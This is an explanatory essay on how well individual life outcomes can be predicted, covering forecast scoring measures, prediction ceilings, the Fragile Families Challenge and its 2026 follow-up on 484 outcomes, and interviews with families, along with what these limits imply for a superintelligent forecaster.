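# Empirical limits on predicting individual lives and social events, and what they imply for superintelligence

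## How predictability is measured and what a ceiling is

Research on predictability concerns how accurately anyone can predict the course of a single human life or a single social event, and from what information. Sociologists have tried to predict school grades, evictions, births and deaths; computer scientists, hit songs and viral posts; and political scientists, elections and wars. Researchers usually choose an outcome, give forecasters information that predates it, and compare the forecasts with what happened. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) traces the hope for a science of social prediction back at least to Newton's day and describes contradictory claims ever since.

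These tests also bear on how much a far more intelligent predictor could gain if lives and political events resist prediction. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task, a wording close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes. It is still bound by physical law, so it must obtain information and finish computing before the event. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar (a system more capable than large organisations of people), but they also deny that it would be omnipotent. A superintelligence would fall far short of the intellect Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows every force and position in the universe and is uncertain of nothing.

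How much a superintelligence could improve on human predictions depends on why they fail, and two different causes can produce the same low score. The data and models may have been poor, in which case more ingenuity would help. Or the outcome may be more like a die roll than the return of a comet, to use Martin and colleagues' comparison, in which case even a perfect forecaster could only state the odds.

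### Scoring a forecast

A flexible model will fit accidental patterns in its training data along with the real ones. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of training, called the *holdout data*, and score the predictions on those alone. With 1,000 families, a team might build its model on 500 and test it on the other 500. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) also pick the best of many models on one set of cases and score it on another, because part of the best model's lead on any one set is due to luck.

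An error figure means little until one knows how hard the task was. A *baseline* is a deliberately simple prediction that serves as the comparison, most often the average outcome in the training data: ŷᵢ = ȳ for every case i. If 6% of the training families lost their homes, the baseline gives every family a 6% risk. *R²* is the share by which a prediction reduces squared error relative to that baseline:

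R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the outcome in case i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and both sums run over the holdout cases. If the baseline's squared errors average 0.50 and the model's average 0.40, R² is 0.20. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. A model that does worse than that scores below zero, with no lower limit. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used this version of R².

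For events that either happen or do not, forecasters state probabilities, and the standard measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

BS = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that if the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q. This is smallest at p = q, so a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. Even this forecast has an expected score of q − q², which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for a 10% risk.

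Missing the true probability by ε adds only ε² to the expected Brier score, so the score penalizes errors about rare events lightly. If the true risk is 10%, a forecaster who rules the event out expects a score of 0.10, and one who says 25% expects a worse 0.1125. A person exposed to the risk might well prefer the second forecaster.

For yes/no outcomes the Brier score and R² turn out to be the same measurement on two scales. Put the stated probability pᵢ in place of ŷᵢ in the formula for R². The numerator becomes n times the forecaster's Brier score. The denominator becomes n times the Brier score of someone who states the base rate every time. The n cancels:

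R² = 1 − BS / BS(base rate)

For a base rate ȳ, the denominator of R² is ȳ − ȳ², plus the square of the difference between the base rates in the training and holdout data if they differ. This rescaling matters because raw Brier scores aren't comparable across tasks. Hoessly simulated two health outcomes with risks modelled on American survey data. Forecasts of osteoporosis, which 7% of the people had, scored a median of 0.064 even though every forecast was ten percentage points too high. Forecasts of smoking got a worse score, 0.168, even though every one matched the true risk exactly. R² removes the effect of the base rate, but comparisons across tasks still need care, as the eviction example below shows.

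*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Among all events given a probability p, a share p should occur, or P(Y = 1 | p) = p. For example, it rains on 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster who gives every case the correct base rate is calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. A low Brier score does not guarantee calibration. A forecaster who gives a 1% risk a probability of zero scores about 0.01, although that probability is wrong in every case.

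Where forecasters must give a flat yes or no, researchers often use the *F1 score*. It is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of predicted events that occurred) and recall R (the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a forecaster predicts civil war in 20 countries, and war breaks out in 40, including 10 of those 20. The forecaster has a precision of 0.50 (10 of 20), a recall of 0.25 (10 of 40) and an F1 of 0.33. F1 doesn't count correct predictions of peace, so a forecaster can't get a good score by always predicting peace.

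*Skill*, finally, is the accuracy that a method adds over a stated baseline. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where the reference may be persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (the historical average for the date). Cantrell and colleagues define it as a difference:

Skill = R²(model) − R²(benchmark)

R² measures a model's skill relative to predicting the average for every case, which is a very weak baseline. A model with an R² of 0.20 has a skill of about 0.02 relative to a one-variable regression with an R² of 0.18.

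### A forecaster who knows every risk

If 5,000 families each have a true eviction risk of 2% and another 5,000 each have a true risk of 10%, about 100 families in the low-risk group and about 500 in the high-risk group will be evicted. The overall eviction rate will be about 6%.

Someone who knows only the base rate says 6% for everybody and scores 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Now let a second forecaster know the true risk of each family. The low-risk half contributes 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 and the high-risk half 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900, so the average is 0.0548. The improvement is 0.0016, and

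R² = 0.0016 / 0.0564 ≈ 0.03

This is very low on the usual scale, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and nobody with the same information could expect to do better. The table adds a third forecaster, who predicts that no family will lose its home. For the F1 column, each forecaster has to use the risks to choose which families to flag.

| Forecast | Brier score | R² | Families flagged | F1 |
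|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every family | 0.0600 | −0.06 | none | 0 (by convention) |
| 6% for every family | 0.0564 | 0 | all | 0.11 |
| True risk, 2% or 10% | 0.0548 | 0.03 | the high-risk half | 0.18 |

The forecaster in the top row is correct for 94% of the families, which is one reason to distrust plain accuracy for rare events. The forecaster in the bottom row predicts five out of every six evictions but raises nine false alarms for every correct one.

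The 0.0016 is the variance of the families' true risks, because each risk lies 0.04 from the average and 0.04² = 0.0016. For any set of risks, a forecaster who knows them all has an expected R² equal to their variance divided by q̄ − q̄², where q̄ is their average. This R² reaches 1 only if every risk is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if everyone has the same risk, even though the forecaster knows that risk exactly.

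So a low R² does not by itself show how well a model captures the risks. A score of 0.03 could come from a model that has every risk exactly right, or from a poor model on a task where 0.60 was achievable.

### What a ceiling is

To tell them apart, we need to know the best possible score, and "possible" can mean several things. The *observed ceiling* is the best accuracy anyone has achieved on a task so far. The *ceiling given the data* is the best accuracy any method could achieve from a fixed set of inputs. The *ceiling in principle* is the best accuracy possible with any inputs that someone could physically obtain before the event.

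In the eviction example, suppose the inputs show only which half a family belongs to, and the best model so far scores 0.02. Then the observed ceiling is 0.02 and the ceiling given the data is 0.03. Now suppose that landlords have already decided which families in the high-risk half to evict, have put each decision in a letter, and will evict exactly those families. A forecaster who had not seen the letters would still be right to give every family in that half a 10% risk, but one who had read them would give 500 families a risk of 100% and the other 4,500 a risk of zero. Only the low-risk half would then contribute error, so the Brier score would drop to 0.0098 and R² would rise to 0.83, for the same families and the same evictions.

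Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make the ceiling given the data precise. Calling the direction of a stock correctly 55% of the time from its past returns would be a striking success, they point out, and the same figure for the movement of the Earth would be a disgrace. They propose to judge a model by how much of the achievable improvement it achieves:

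Completeness = (Err(baseline) − Err(model)) / (Err(baseline) − Err(best))

With squared error, completeness is the model's R² divided by the best possible R² from the same inputs. The forecaster who knows each family's risk group makes forecasts that are 100% complete at an R² of 0.03, but only about 3% complete once the letters count among the inputs. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that it makes sense to look for a better model when forecasts are far below the ceiling, but that only new variables help when they are close to it. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) call the error that remains at this ceiling irreducible, and the rest learning error.

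### Chance and ignorance

"Irreducible" is ambiguous here because it covers two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard examples. Uncertainty about a coin toss is *aleatoric* because it comes from chance in the process itself, so even the best model can only give probabilities. Uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is *epistemic* because it comes from what the predictor doesn't know, and looking the word up in a dictionary removes it. The odds may be even in both cases.

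The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of cases that overlap on one variable, so that some cases look like coin tosses, but separate cleanly once a second variable is added. The landlord's letters separate the high-risk families in the same way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) criticizes the term "aleatoric" for mixing irreducibility relative to a chosen model with irreducibility in the underlying laws. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common shorthand that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would remove. It proves that some uncertainty involves no chance, remains after any amount of data of the original kind, and disappears with a single observation of another kind. For example, a million more questionnaires that record only the risk group would leave the 10%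 unchanged, while looking in the landlord's desk would resolve the uncertainty for a given family.

When a study attributes its error to irreducible uncertainty, the claim is usually about the ceiling given the data. Only the error that remains at the ceiling in principle could be chance in the strong sense, and even some of that may come from not knowing facts that existed but that no instrument could have collected in time.

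The ceiling also depends on how the outcome is defined. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, note that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now, and that predicting "whether somebody will have a child" is a different task from predicting "when". A ceiling therefore applies to a particular combination of outcome, inputs and time span rather than to a person.

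### Why studies usually find only the observed ceiling

The best score among the models tested in a study is a lower bound on how well any model could predict the outcome from the same inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that nobody can infer the ceiling, the best achievable R², from the R² of any existing model. A contest with many teams makes it less likely that a low score is due to one researcher's bad choices, but a method that no team thought of might still score higher.

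What Fudenberg and colleagues call table lookup is a direct way to estimate the ceiling given the data. It sorts the cases into groups with identical inputs and predicts each group's average. The variation that remains within the groups is error that no method could remove using those inputs. Table lookup works when each combination of inputs appears many times, as in a laboratory experiment that gives many people the same few choices. More detailed inputs about people's lives may raise the ceiling, but they also make it harder to measure, because fewer people share the same inputs. Thirty yes/no questions allow more than a billion sets of answers, so in a survey of a few thousand families, most groups would contain only one family and have no variation to measure.

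Researchers have no procedure for measuring the ceiling in principle, except in simulated worlds where they set the element of chance themselves. Yan and Rahal split prediction error into an aleatoric, or irreducible, part and several epistemic parts from badly measured outcomes, missing or badly measured inputs, and imperfect models. Researchers can't observe the aleatoric part separately or know which data will become collectible. Yan and Rahal conclude that it is impossible to know whether any reducible error remains, and that researchers should speak only tentatively about how predictable anything is.

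A low score in a single study does not establish that lives are unpredictable, but the mere possibility of better data is no reason to expect that they would become predictable. Yan and Rahal recommend varying the inputs to see how fast the error falls, which can provide evidence either way. If the error hardly falls as the inputs get much richer, the case for a low ceiling grows stronger, though never conclusive. The argument that a superintelligence would meet the same limits as human forecasters needs this kind of evidence because it is about the ceiling in principle.

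## The Fragile Families Challenge and its follow-up on 484 outcomes

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers took part in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest organised by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues. The teams all used the same data to try to predict what had become of several thousand American children and their parents. Later studies of how well lives can be predicted often compare their results with the contest's scores.

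The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which recruited families in large US cities when a child was born, around 2000, and deliberately included many unmarried parents. Interviewers returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned mothers and fathers, and by age 9 also the child and the child's teacher. At ages 3, 5 and 9 they also visited the home, where they gave the child psychological tests, measured height and weight, and recorded the condition of the home and neighbourhood. Social scientists had designed the study to research how children's lives unfold, and by 2020 they had published more than 750 journal articles using its data.

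### The common task method

Salganik's group borrowed the Challenge's design from machine learning, where researchers call it the *common task method*. An organiser recruits many people to predict the same outcomes from the same data, using any technique they like. The organiser then scores everyone with the same error measure on holdout data that no participant has.

The method makes a surprising result hard to dismiss. Because the organiser withholds the answers, a high score is unlikely to result from overfitting or from trying many analyses and publishing the best one, as a sceptic might suspect if a single team reported its own score. A low score is hard to blame on one team's bad choices when many teams have tried and failed.

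A contest of this kind needs outcomes that have been recorded but that no participant has seen. Every long-running survey has such data between collecting a new round of interviews and releasing it, and Salganik and colleagues used the period after the age-15 interviews. They picked six outcomes from the 1,617 new variables: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's "grit" (a measure of perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, its material hardship, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

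Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also received the six outcomes for half of the families. Lundberg and colleagues report that 2,121 families were used for training, 530 for a leaderboard where teams could check their progress during the five-month contest, and 1,591 for final scoring.

The task was easier than true forecasting because the training half included outcomes at age 15. For example, if a recession had pushed up layoffs after the children turned nine, the teams could have learned that from the training families, while someone forecasting when the children were nine could not have.

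### What the teams achieved

*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) lists the best holdout R² that any team reached. The last column below shows how much this reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error compared with predicting the average for everyone, calculated as 1 − √(1 − R²).

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
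| GPA | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 3% |
| Job training | 0.05 | 3% |
| Layoff | 0.03 | 2% |

If grades had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, someone who predicted the average for every child would typically miss by 0.70 points, and the winning team would miss by 0.63.

A benchmark regression with only four variables was slightly less accurate than the best submission and beat many of the others. An expert chose the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, all recorded at the birth, plus the outcome itself (or something close to it) measured at age nine, six years before the outcomes being predicted. Salganik and colleagues put these into a linear regression, or a logistic one for the yes/no outcomes. The other 12,900 or so variables and five months of competitive modelling therefore added little accuracy.

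*Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*, a 2018 paper by the team that came first on those three outcomes, attributes the team's success to existing methods and careful handling of the data. The same team came 8th on material hardship and 11th on eviction. Rankings also depended partly on luck. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such contests can establish, notes that the top-ranked model for GPA changes in more than half of random redraws of the test families.

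Although the teams prepared the data and built their models in many different ways, their predictions were similar. For each of the six outcomes, even the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining submissions therefore barely improved the predictions, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models.

Salganik and colleagues also plotted the squared error of every submission for every family and found that all teams made small errors for most families and large errors for the same few. The hard cases tended to be children with unusually high or low grades and, for the yes/no outcomes, families that had experienced the event.

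Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't show that these families led especially unpredictable lives. If every model's predictions stay close to the average, every model will have large errors for the people who end up far from it. In the earlier eviction example, a forecast of 6% has a squared error of 0.88 for a family that is evicted and 0.004 for one that isn't, whichever model produced the forecast. The agreement between submissions could also have more than one explanation. Forecasters who all knew each family's true risk would agree exactly and still be far from the outcomes. But forecasters might also agree because they all lacked the same information or had too few families to learn from.

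### How far the low scores generalise

The scores in the table are observed ceilings. Whether they are close to the ceiling given the data depends mostly on sample size. With 160 varied submissions, a better choice of standard method would probably not have changed much. But there were about six variables for every training family, which is hard for any method. Even if none of the 12,942 variables were related to grades, about 650 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and a model has to tell these chance results from real patterns. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives this as one of the main reasons not to read the scores as bounds on predictability. With many more families and the same questions, the best R² could well have been higher.

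The ceiling on accuracy would also change with different input data. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons. Later interviews with some of the families showed that the survey had left out other things it could have covered.

All six outcomes were self-reports, which sets a separate limit because nobody can predict random mistakes in the answers. If a fifth of the variance in reported grades were reporting error, even a forecaster who knew every child's true grades would have an R² of only 0.80. Such error would keep R² below 1, but it can't explain a score of 0.19 unless the reports were nearly worthless.

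The results may also depend on whom the Challenge studied and at what age. The families were poorer than average and lived in cities, and fifteen is a volatile age. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* contrasts the Challenge with work by Zheng and Cheng (2025) on Americans in their forties, where the R² for hourly wages (on a logarithmic scale) reached 0.53, although total income and employment status remained hard to predict. The gap between inputs and outcomes was also long, at six years. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, raises the possibility that life trajectories are inherently unpredictable over such a delay. The Challenge could not test this because it used only one delay.

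Salganik and colleagues claim only a credible estimate of how predictable six outcomes are from one set of variables in one group of people. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* goes a little further, accepting that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people, but it rejects the stronger conclusion that lives are inherently unpredictable. Its position seems about right.

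### Understanding without prediction

The data barely helped anyone predict which households would be evicted. This is awkward for social scientists, many of whom believed that hundreds of articles based on the same data had helped them understand such families' lives better. Salganik and colleagues offer at least three ways to reconcile that belief with the poor predictions.

One response is to take prediction as the measure of understanding and admit that researchers understand child development poorly. Another is to deny that prediction is a good measure, since a careful description or causal estimate can be sound without being much use for predicting individual outcomes. The paper's example is research on the wealth gap between black and white Americans, which can be accurate even if nobody can predict a given person's wealth.

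A causal effect can likewise be worth having but nearly useless for predicting one child's grades. Suppose a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.2 points for the half of the children who attend it, and grades again have a standard deviation of 0.7. Each child's expected grade is then 0.1 points above or below the overall average, depending on attendance, so knowing who attended gives an R² of 0.1² / 0.7² ≈ 0.02. A school would still be glad to have such a programme, and an experiment with enough children would easily detect the effect.

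The remaining possibility is that existing knowledge is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why these outcomes should be hard to predict even with good data. Salganik and colleagues don't propose such a theory, but they point to research on the weather and the stock market, where researchers study unpredictability itself. This possibility is the most important of the three for the ceiling in principle, because no contest can measure that ceiling, while a well-tested theory might at least help us work out where to expect it.

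### From six outcomes to 484

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and the organisers could have happened to pick hard ones. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues, including Salganik, reported trying to predict nearly everything the same survey had measured at age 15 that made sense as a target. They started with 1,616 variables, added 41 scales (scores that combine several questions) and two outcomes from the Challenge, and removed 1,175 variables, several hundred of which were questions that some respondents had skipped because of earlier answers. The remaining 484 outcomes included seizures, school suspensions and whether the home was dark inside.

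No expert can build 484 models by hand, so the group automated the work. They use *pipeline* to mean a complete procedure for turning the raw variables into predictions. Each pipeline rescales the inputs in one of two ways, selects between 1 and 50 variables by one of ten rules, and fits one of 17 types of model, which makes up to 340 combinations. The group also varied the settings of each model type, and so trained up to 15,160 models per outcome.

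The Challenge had used the same holdout families to pick the best submission and to score it, which slightly inflates the winner's score. To avoid this, the group divided the families into five parts, used four to choose the best pipeline, scored that pipeline on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for scoring.

The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of them it was zero or below.

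Automation might have reduced accuracy, which can be checked against the Challenge's results. For each of the five outcomes that appear in both studies, the Challenge's best score lies within the 95% confidence interval of the new estimate, although it is slightly higher in four cases. The new models had fewer families to train on, at most about 1,700, and the Challenge's method of picking a winner would also account for part of the difference.

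The 484 outcomes are what one survey recorded, and there is little reason to forecast some of them, such as whether the youth appeared nervous to the interviewer. Interviewers' observations had a median R² of −0.03 and covered at most 500 families. The overall median of 0.03 therefore doesn't measure how predictable life is in general, but it does show that the six outcomes the Challenge's organisers chose weren't unusually hard to predict.

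### What could be predicted

Some outcomes were far more predictable than any in the Challenge. The table shows several, with the R² of the winning pipeline and of a benchmark even simpler than the Challenge's. This benchmark is a regression on the single variable with the strongest linear association with the outcome, which an algorithm picks without any expertise.

| Outcome at age 15 | One variable | Winning pipeline | Skill |
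|---|---|---|---|
| Main caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Height | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Weight-for-age percentile | 0.57 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Number of other biological children in the household | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Most of these outcomes change slowly. A household with a high income when the child is nine will usually have one six years later, and a diagnosis of asthma stays on the record. Forecasters succeed here largely by assuming that things will stay as they are, and one variable is enough for that. Over all 484 outcomes, the median skill relative to the one-variable benchmark was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was still only 0.06. The benchmark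 was one of the candidates, yet it beat the winning pipeline for 31% of the outcomes. This shows how noisy it was to choose a winner from so few families.

The winning pipeline's skill on height was unusually high, at 0.29, because it was compared with a model that used only the child's sex. The algorithm had picked sex as the single variable, and it gives an R² of 0.33 because fifteen-year-old boys are on average taller than girls. Cantrell and colleagues then added the child's height percentile at age nine by hand, and R² rose to 0.62. The winning pipeline also scored 0.62, so it predicted height no better than a model using only sex and earlier height. For the youths' self-reported height, the pipeline had a small advantage, with an R² of 0.61 compared with 0.58 for the two-variable model.

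Measured skill therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Some of the other apparent successes might shrink in the same way if the right second variable were added to their baselines. The Challenge's four-variable benchmark was hard to beat partly because an expert had included the earlier value of the outcome. Even at 0.62, the typical error would be about 5.5 centimetres if heights had a standard deviation of 9 centimetres.

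Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, against 0.02 for those that concerned only the youth. This could be partly because parents had answered many of their questions before, while nobody had asked the children at nine about dating or grade point averages. But the difference remained when the researchers separated outcomes with an earlier measurement from those without one. Adults may lead more settled lives than teenagers, though the study can't distinguish this from other differences between the two sets of questions.

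Scales were also more predictable than other outcomes, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02. One would expect this if chance affects each answer, because chance variations tend to cancel when the answers are added up. The material hardship scale averages 11 items, including hunger, unpaid bills and eviction. In the Challenge it had the highest score of the six outcomes, 0.23, while eviction alone reached 0.05. Some of that difference arises because eviction is rare, which keeps R² low even for a forecaster who knows every family's true risk. Still, a family's overall hardship seems easier to predict than the particular form it will take.

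These figures are interim. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only 2,121 of the 4,242 families. They have set the other half aside for a single confirmatory run after peer review, and plan to run the full sample if the two halves agree. The study does not independently replicate the Challenge, because it uses the same survey and the half analyzed so far corresponds to the Challenge's training families. The pipelines also rank variables one at a time and keep at most 50, so they could miss a variable that matters only in combination with others.

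### Newer models

The 2026 study used methods similar to those of the Challenge's participants, because the group kept to techniques that were available in mature software libraries when it began. It did not test tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are trained in advance to perform well on many different tables of data and might suit small samples. Cantrell and colleagues say it is an open question how well these models would perform on this survey. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Challenge with such models or with large language models. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, by Satish, Hafner and colleagues, does test a language model, but on Dutch population registers.

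The nearest substitute is Wolfram (2025), *Large language models predict cognition and education*, which used data from a British study of children born in a single week of 1958. At age eleven, the children wrote essays of about 250 words in response to the instruction "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. He added measures such as vocabulary and spelling, then trained an ensemble of standard models to predict how far each child would get in education by age 33. He did the same with the teachers' ratings at age eleven and with genetic scores from blood samples.

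| Inputs | R² for education at age 33 |
|---|---|
| Family background, simple regression | 0.18 |
| Family background, ensemble of models | 0.19 |
| Genetic scores | 0.19 |
| Essays | 0.26 |
| Teachers' ratings | 0.29 |
| Essays, ratings and genetic scores together | 0.38 |

Wolfram's family-background model, which was modeled on the Challenge's benchmark, scored about as high as the Challenge's teams had for grades. Replacing the simple regression with an ensemble raised its R² by only 0.01, while using different inputs doubled it. This would be expected if the regression was already close to the limit of what background data can predict, and the essays, ratings and genetic scores had a higher limit. The choice of language model mattered less than the inputs, as embeddings from GPT-4 did about as well as those from GPT-3.5.

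The comparison with the Challenge is loose, however. Final education is a different outcome from self-reported grades at fifteen, and the British children were more homogeneous. Wolfram's background model contained no earlier measure of schoolwork, so it was easier to beat than the Challenge's benchmark. Wolfram also points out that the Challenge's participants already had test scores and a teacher survey, so richer inputs can't fully explain the higher score.

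His most striking result is an R² of 0.70 for general cognitive ability, close to the agreement between two sittings of the same intelligence test. But the children took the ability tests at eleven, when they also wrote the essays, so this is more a measurement of their ability at that age than a forecast. For traits such as motivation at school, predictions from the essays reached an R² of 0.08 and those from teachers' ratings 0.09, little better than the Challenge's 0.06 for grit.

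## Interviews with forty families on why predictions failed

The Challenge's scores measure how far the forecasts missed, but not why, so a team that included Salganik went back to 40 of the families and asked them about their lives. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports what they learned, concentrating on the child's GPA at fifteen. GPA was the average of self-reported grades in four subjects and could range from 1.00 to 4.00.

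### Choosing and interviewing the families

The team used the winning model for GPA to decide which families to visit. They picked three cities and considered only families from the Challenge's final holdout set, whose children's grades had not been used to train the model. In each city, they sorted the children into thirds by predicted GPA. From each third, they took the child whose grades most exceeded the prediction and the child whose grades fell furthest below it. They then split the rest of that third into three groups by how their grades compared with the predictions, and drew one child at random from each group. This gave them 15 children per city and 45 in all, of whom 18 were extreme cases.

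The less extreme cases are a check. Many families go through a death, a divorce or a move in six years, so researchers who visited only the children whose outcomes were predicted least accurately would find plenty of upheaval and might mistake it for the reason the predictions failed.

The team reached 40 families, including two replacements. According to the longer working paper by Lundberg and colleagues, the five families they neither reached nor replaced included more children with lower grades than predicted, though five is probably too few to matter much.

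Sixteen researchers held 114 interviews with 39 of the young adults and 34 parents or other main caregivers. They asked for a whole life history, focusing on the years between ages nine and fifteen. Two researchers attended each interview. The one who led it didn't know the child's grades at fifteen or the prediction error, so couldn't steer the conversation towards an explanation. The other knew both and asked further questions at the end. The families knew how school had gone, though, and people tend to remember their past in a way that makes sense of how it turned out.

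### Two parts of the error

Lundberg and colleagues organised what they heard using a standard result about squared error. They call children with the same value on every input *observationally identical*. A model has to give all such children the same prediction, although their grades will differ. The prediction that minimises squared error for the group is its average grade.

Write Y for a child's actual GPA and X for the inputs. Let m(X) be the true average among all children in the population with those inputs, and f(X) the prediction of a trained model. Then

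Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

Squaring both sides and averaging over children and over possible training samples gives

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²] + 2E[(Y − m)(m − f)]

The last term is zero. For a given trained model and a given group of observationally identical children, m − f is a constant, while Y − m averages zero by the definition of m. (This step requires holdout data, because fitting a model to a child's own grade pulls the prediction towards that grade.) What remains is

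E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²]

or, in words, expected squared error = *irreducible error* + *learning error*.

Suppose the children in one group have an average GPA of 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model predicts 3.1. Its expected squared error for the group is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. A perfect model would predict 2.9 and still have an error of 0.36.

Nobody knows how the Challenge's error divides between these two parts. The best R² for GPA was 0.19, so 81% of the baseline's squared error remained. Dividing that remainder would require knowing m(X), which table lookup can't estimate with so many variables. For the same reason, nobody can divide the error for any one child the team interviewed. The cases show how an error of a given kind could arise, but not how much of the total it makes up.

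### Events, missing questions and coarse answers

Bella's parents (all names are pseudonyms) finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs. The model predicted a GPA of 3.06, but her actual GPA was 1.50, according to Salganik and Edin. Her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed after the age-nine interviews, so no questionnaire at that age could have recorded these events. Bella, now more or less without a parent, began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

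For Charles, the intervening event was minor. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room under his parents' supervision. During the term that the survey asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a GPA of 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother then stopped him from working there, and he told the interviewers that he got As in all the later years. Using GPA from a single term contributed to the error, since an average over several years would have reduced the effect of one bad term.

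Better information at age nine might have helped a forecaster estimate the probability of such events, but it would hardly have improved the forecast. If a forecaster had known that Bella's father had a 10% chance of dying before she turned fifteen, and that his death would lower her GPA by 1.5 points, the right correction would have been to lower the forecast by 0.15 points, from 3.06 to 2.91.

Lola's GPA was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. When she was young, her mother's illegal activities put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that let her enrol in a better school. The survey's designers could have asked about such helpers but didn't.

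In the interviews, the team found no small set of extra variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. This is some evidence that adding a few survey questions wouldn't solve the problem, but interviews capture only what people notice and remember. They can't detect genetic differences, for instance, which predicted education about as well as family background did in Wolfram's British data.

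The survey had covered Hennessey's difficulty, which was her relationship with her mother. At nine she rated how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview she described a mother who ignored her, fought with her physically and sometimes put her out of the house. Her survey answer placed her in the same category as children whose relationships with their mothers were merely cool. Her predicted GPA was 2.71, and her actual GPA was 1.25.

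Lundberg and colleagues sort these cases into three sources of irreducible error: events after the inputs were collected (Bella and Charles), features never measured (Lola) and features measured imperfectly (Hennessey). Lola and Hennessey may also fit the first category. Lola's mother also had a steady job with an aunt "in recent years", which may well mean after the age-nine interviews, and Hennessey's worst fights with her mother may have come after them too. More seriously, the paper doesn't report how often comparable things happened to the children with accurate predictions. Without that comparison, the link between a given event and a given error is plausible but unproven.

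### Too few families and the wrong kind of model

The interviews are less informative about learning error, which depends on the model and its training sample. But they suggest why discarding most of the variables isn't a safe way to reduce it. One boy told the team about a wealthy family from another state who had mentored him. Another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement so the boy could pursue his interest in fitness. A survey would need even more questions to capture such influences.

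But rare circumstances are hard to learn from. If 10 of the 2,121 training families had a landlord like that, and grades had a standard deviation of 0.7, those 10 children's average grade would have a standard error of 0.7/√10 ≈ 0.22. A real benefit of 0.2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Combinations of variables make estimation even harder. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and assumes that only single variables and pairs matter. The model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate, about 236 for every training family.

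Modellers cope by restricting the form of the model, but the restriction can be wrong. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however many families are in the data. A model that only adds up the effects of separate variables could also be wrong about Lola's neighbour, because it would give her the same effect in every home. She presumably mattered so much because Lola's mother often couldn't help, and would have changed little in a home with two attentive parents.

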